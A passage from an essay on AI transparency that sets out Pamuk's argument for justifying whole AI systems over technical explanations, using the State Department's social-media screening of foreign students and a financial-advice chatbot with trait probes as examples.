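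Her objection to technical transparency, by contrast, is that an account of a model's inputs, parameters and calculations gives the public too much detail and too little help understanding it. People then depend on experts to select and translate the information, and these experts often work for the companies that built the system. Many explanation methods also use a second, simpler model to represent the first, so the public has to trust the experts' judgement about what the simpler one leaves out.

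Pamuk wants governments to justify the whole system instead. Officials would have to explain why they chose its goal, how well it meets that goal, and who gains or loses from its use. One of her cases is the US State Department's use of AI to search foreign students' social media for signs of support for terrorist groups. A list of heavily weighted phrases might help students avoid them, but the public couldn't use it to judge whether the government should be revoking visas on this basis.

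Her first objection is weaker for a chatbot, since someone with $8,000 can ignore its advice or ask elsewhere. Her second may be stronger, because the company chooses which traits to display, how to scale them and what to call them, and with a closed model no outsider can check the readings. Even if a probe is accurate and the user understands it, the user still has to trust the company about the score and the choice of what to score.

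Individual explanations remain necessary, because CK needed to know why she was refused a phone contract. Pamuk accepts that transparency can help people contest decisions but objects to relying on it alone. A company whose chatbot gives financial advice could supplement individual displays by publishing the average savings targets the chatbot recommends to men and to women, and explaining why the company accepts any difference.
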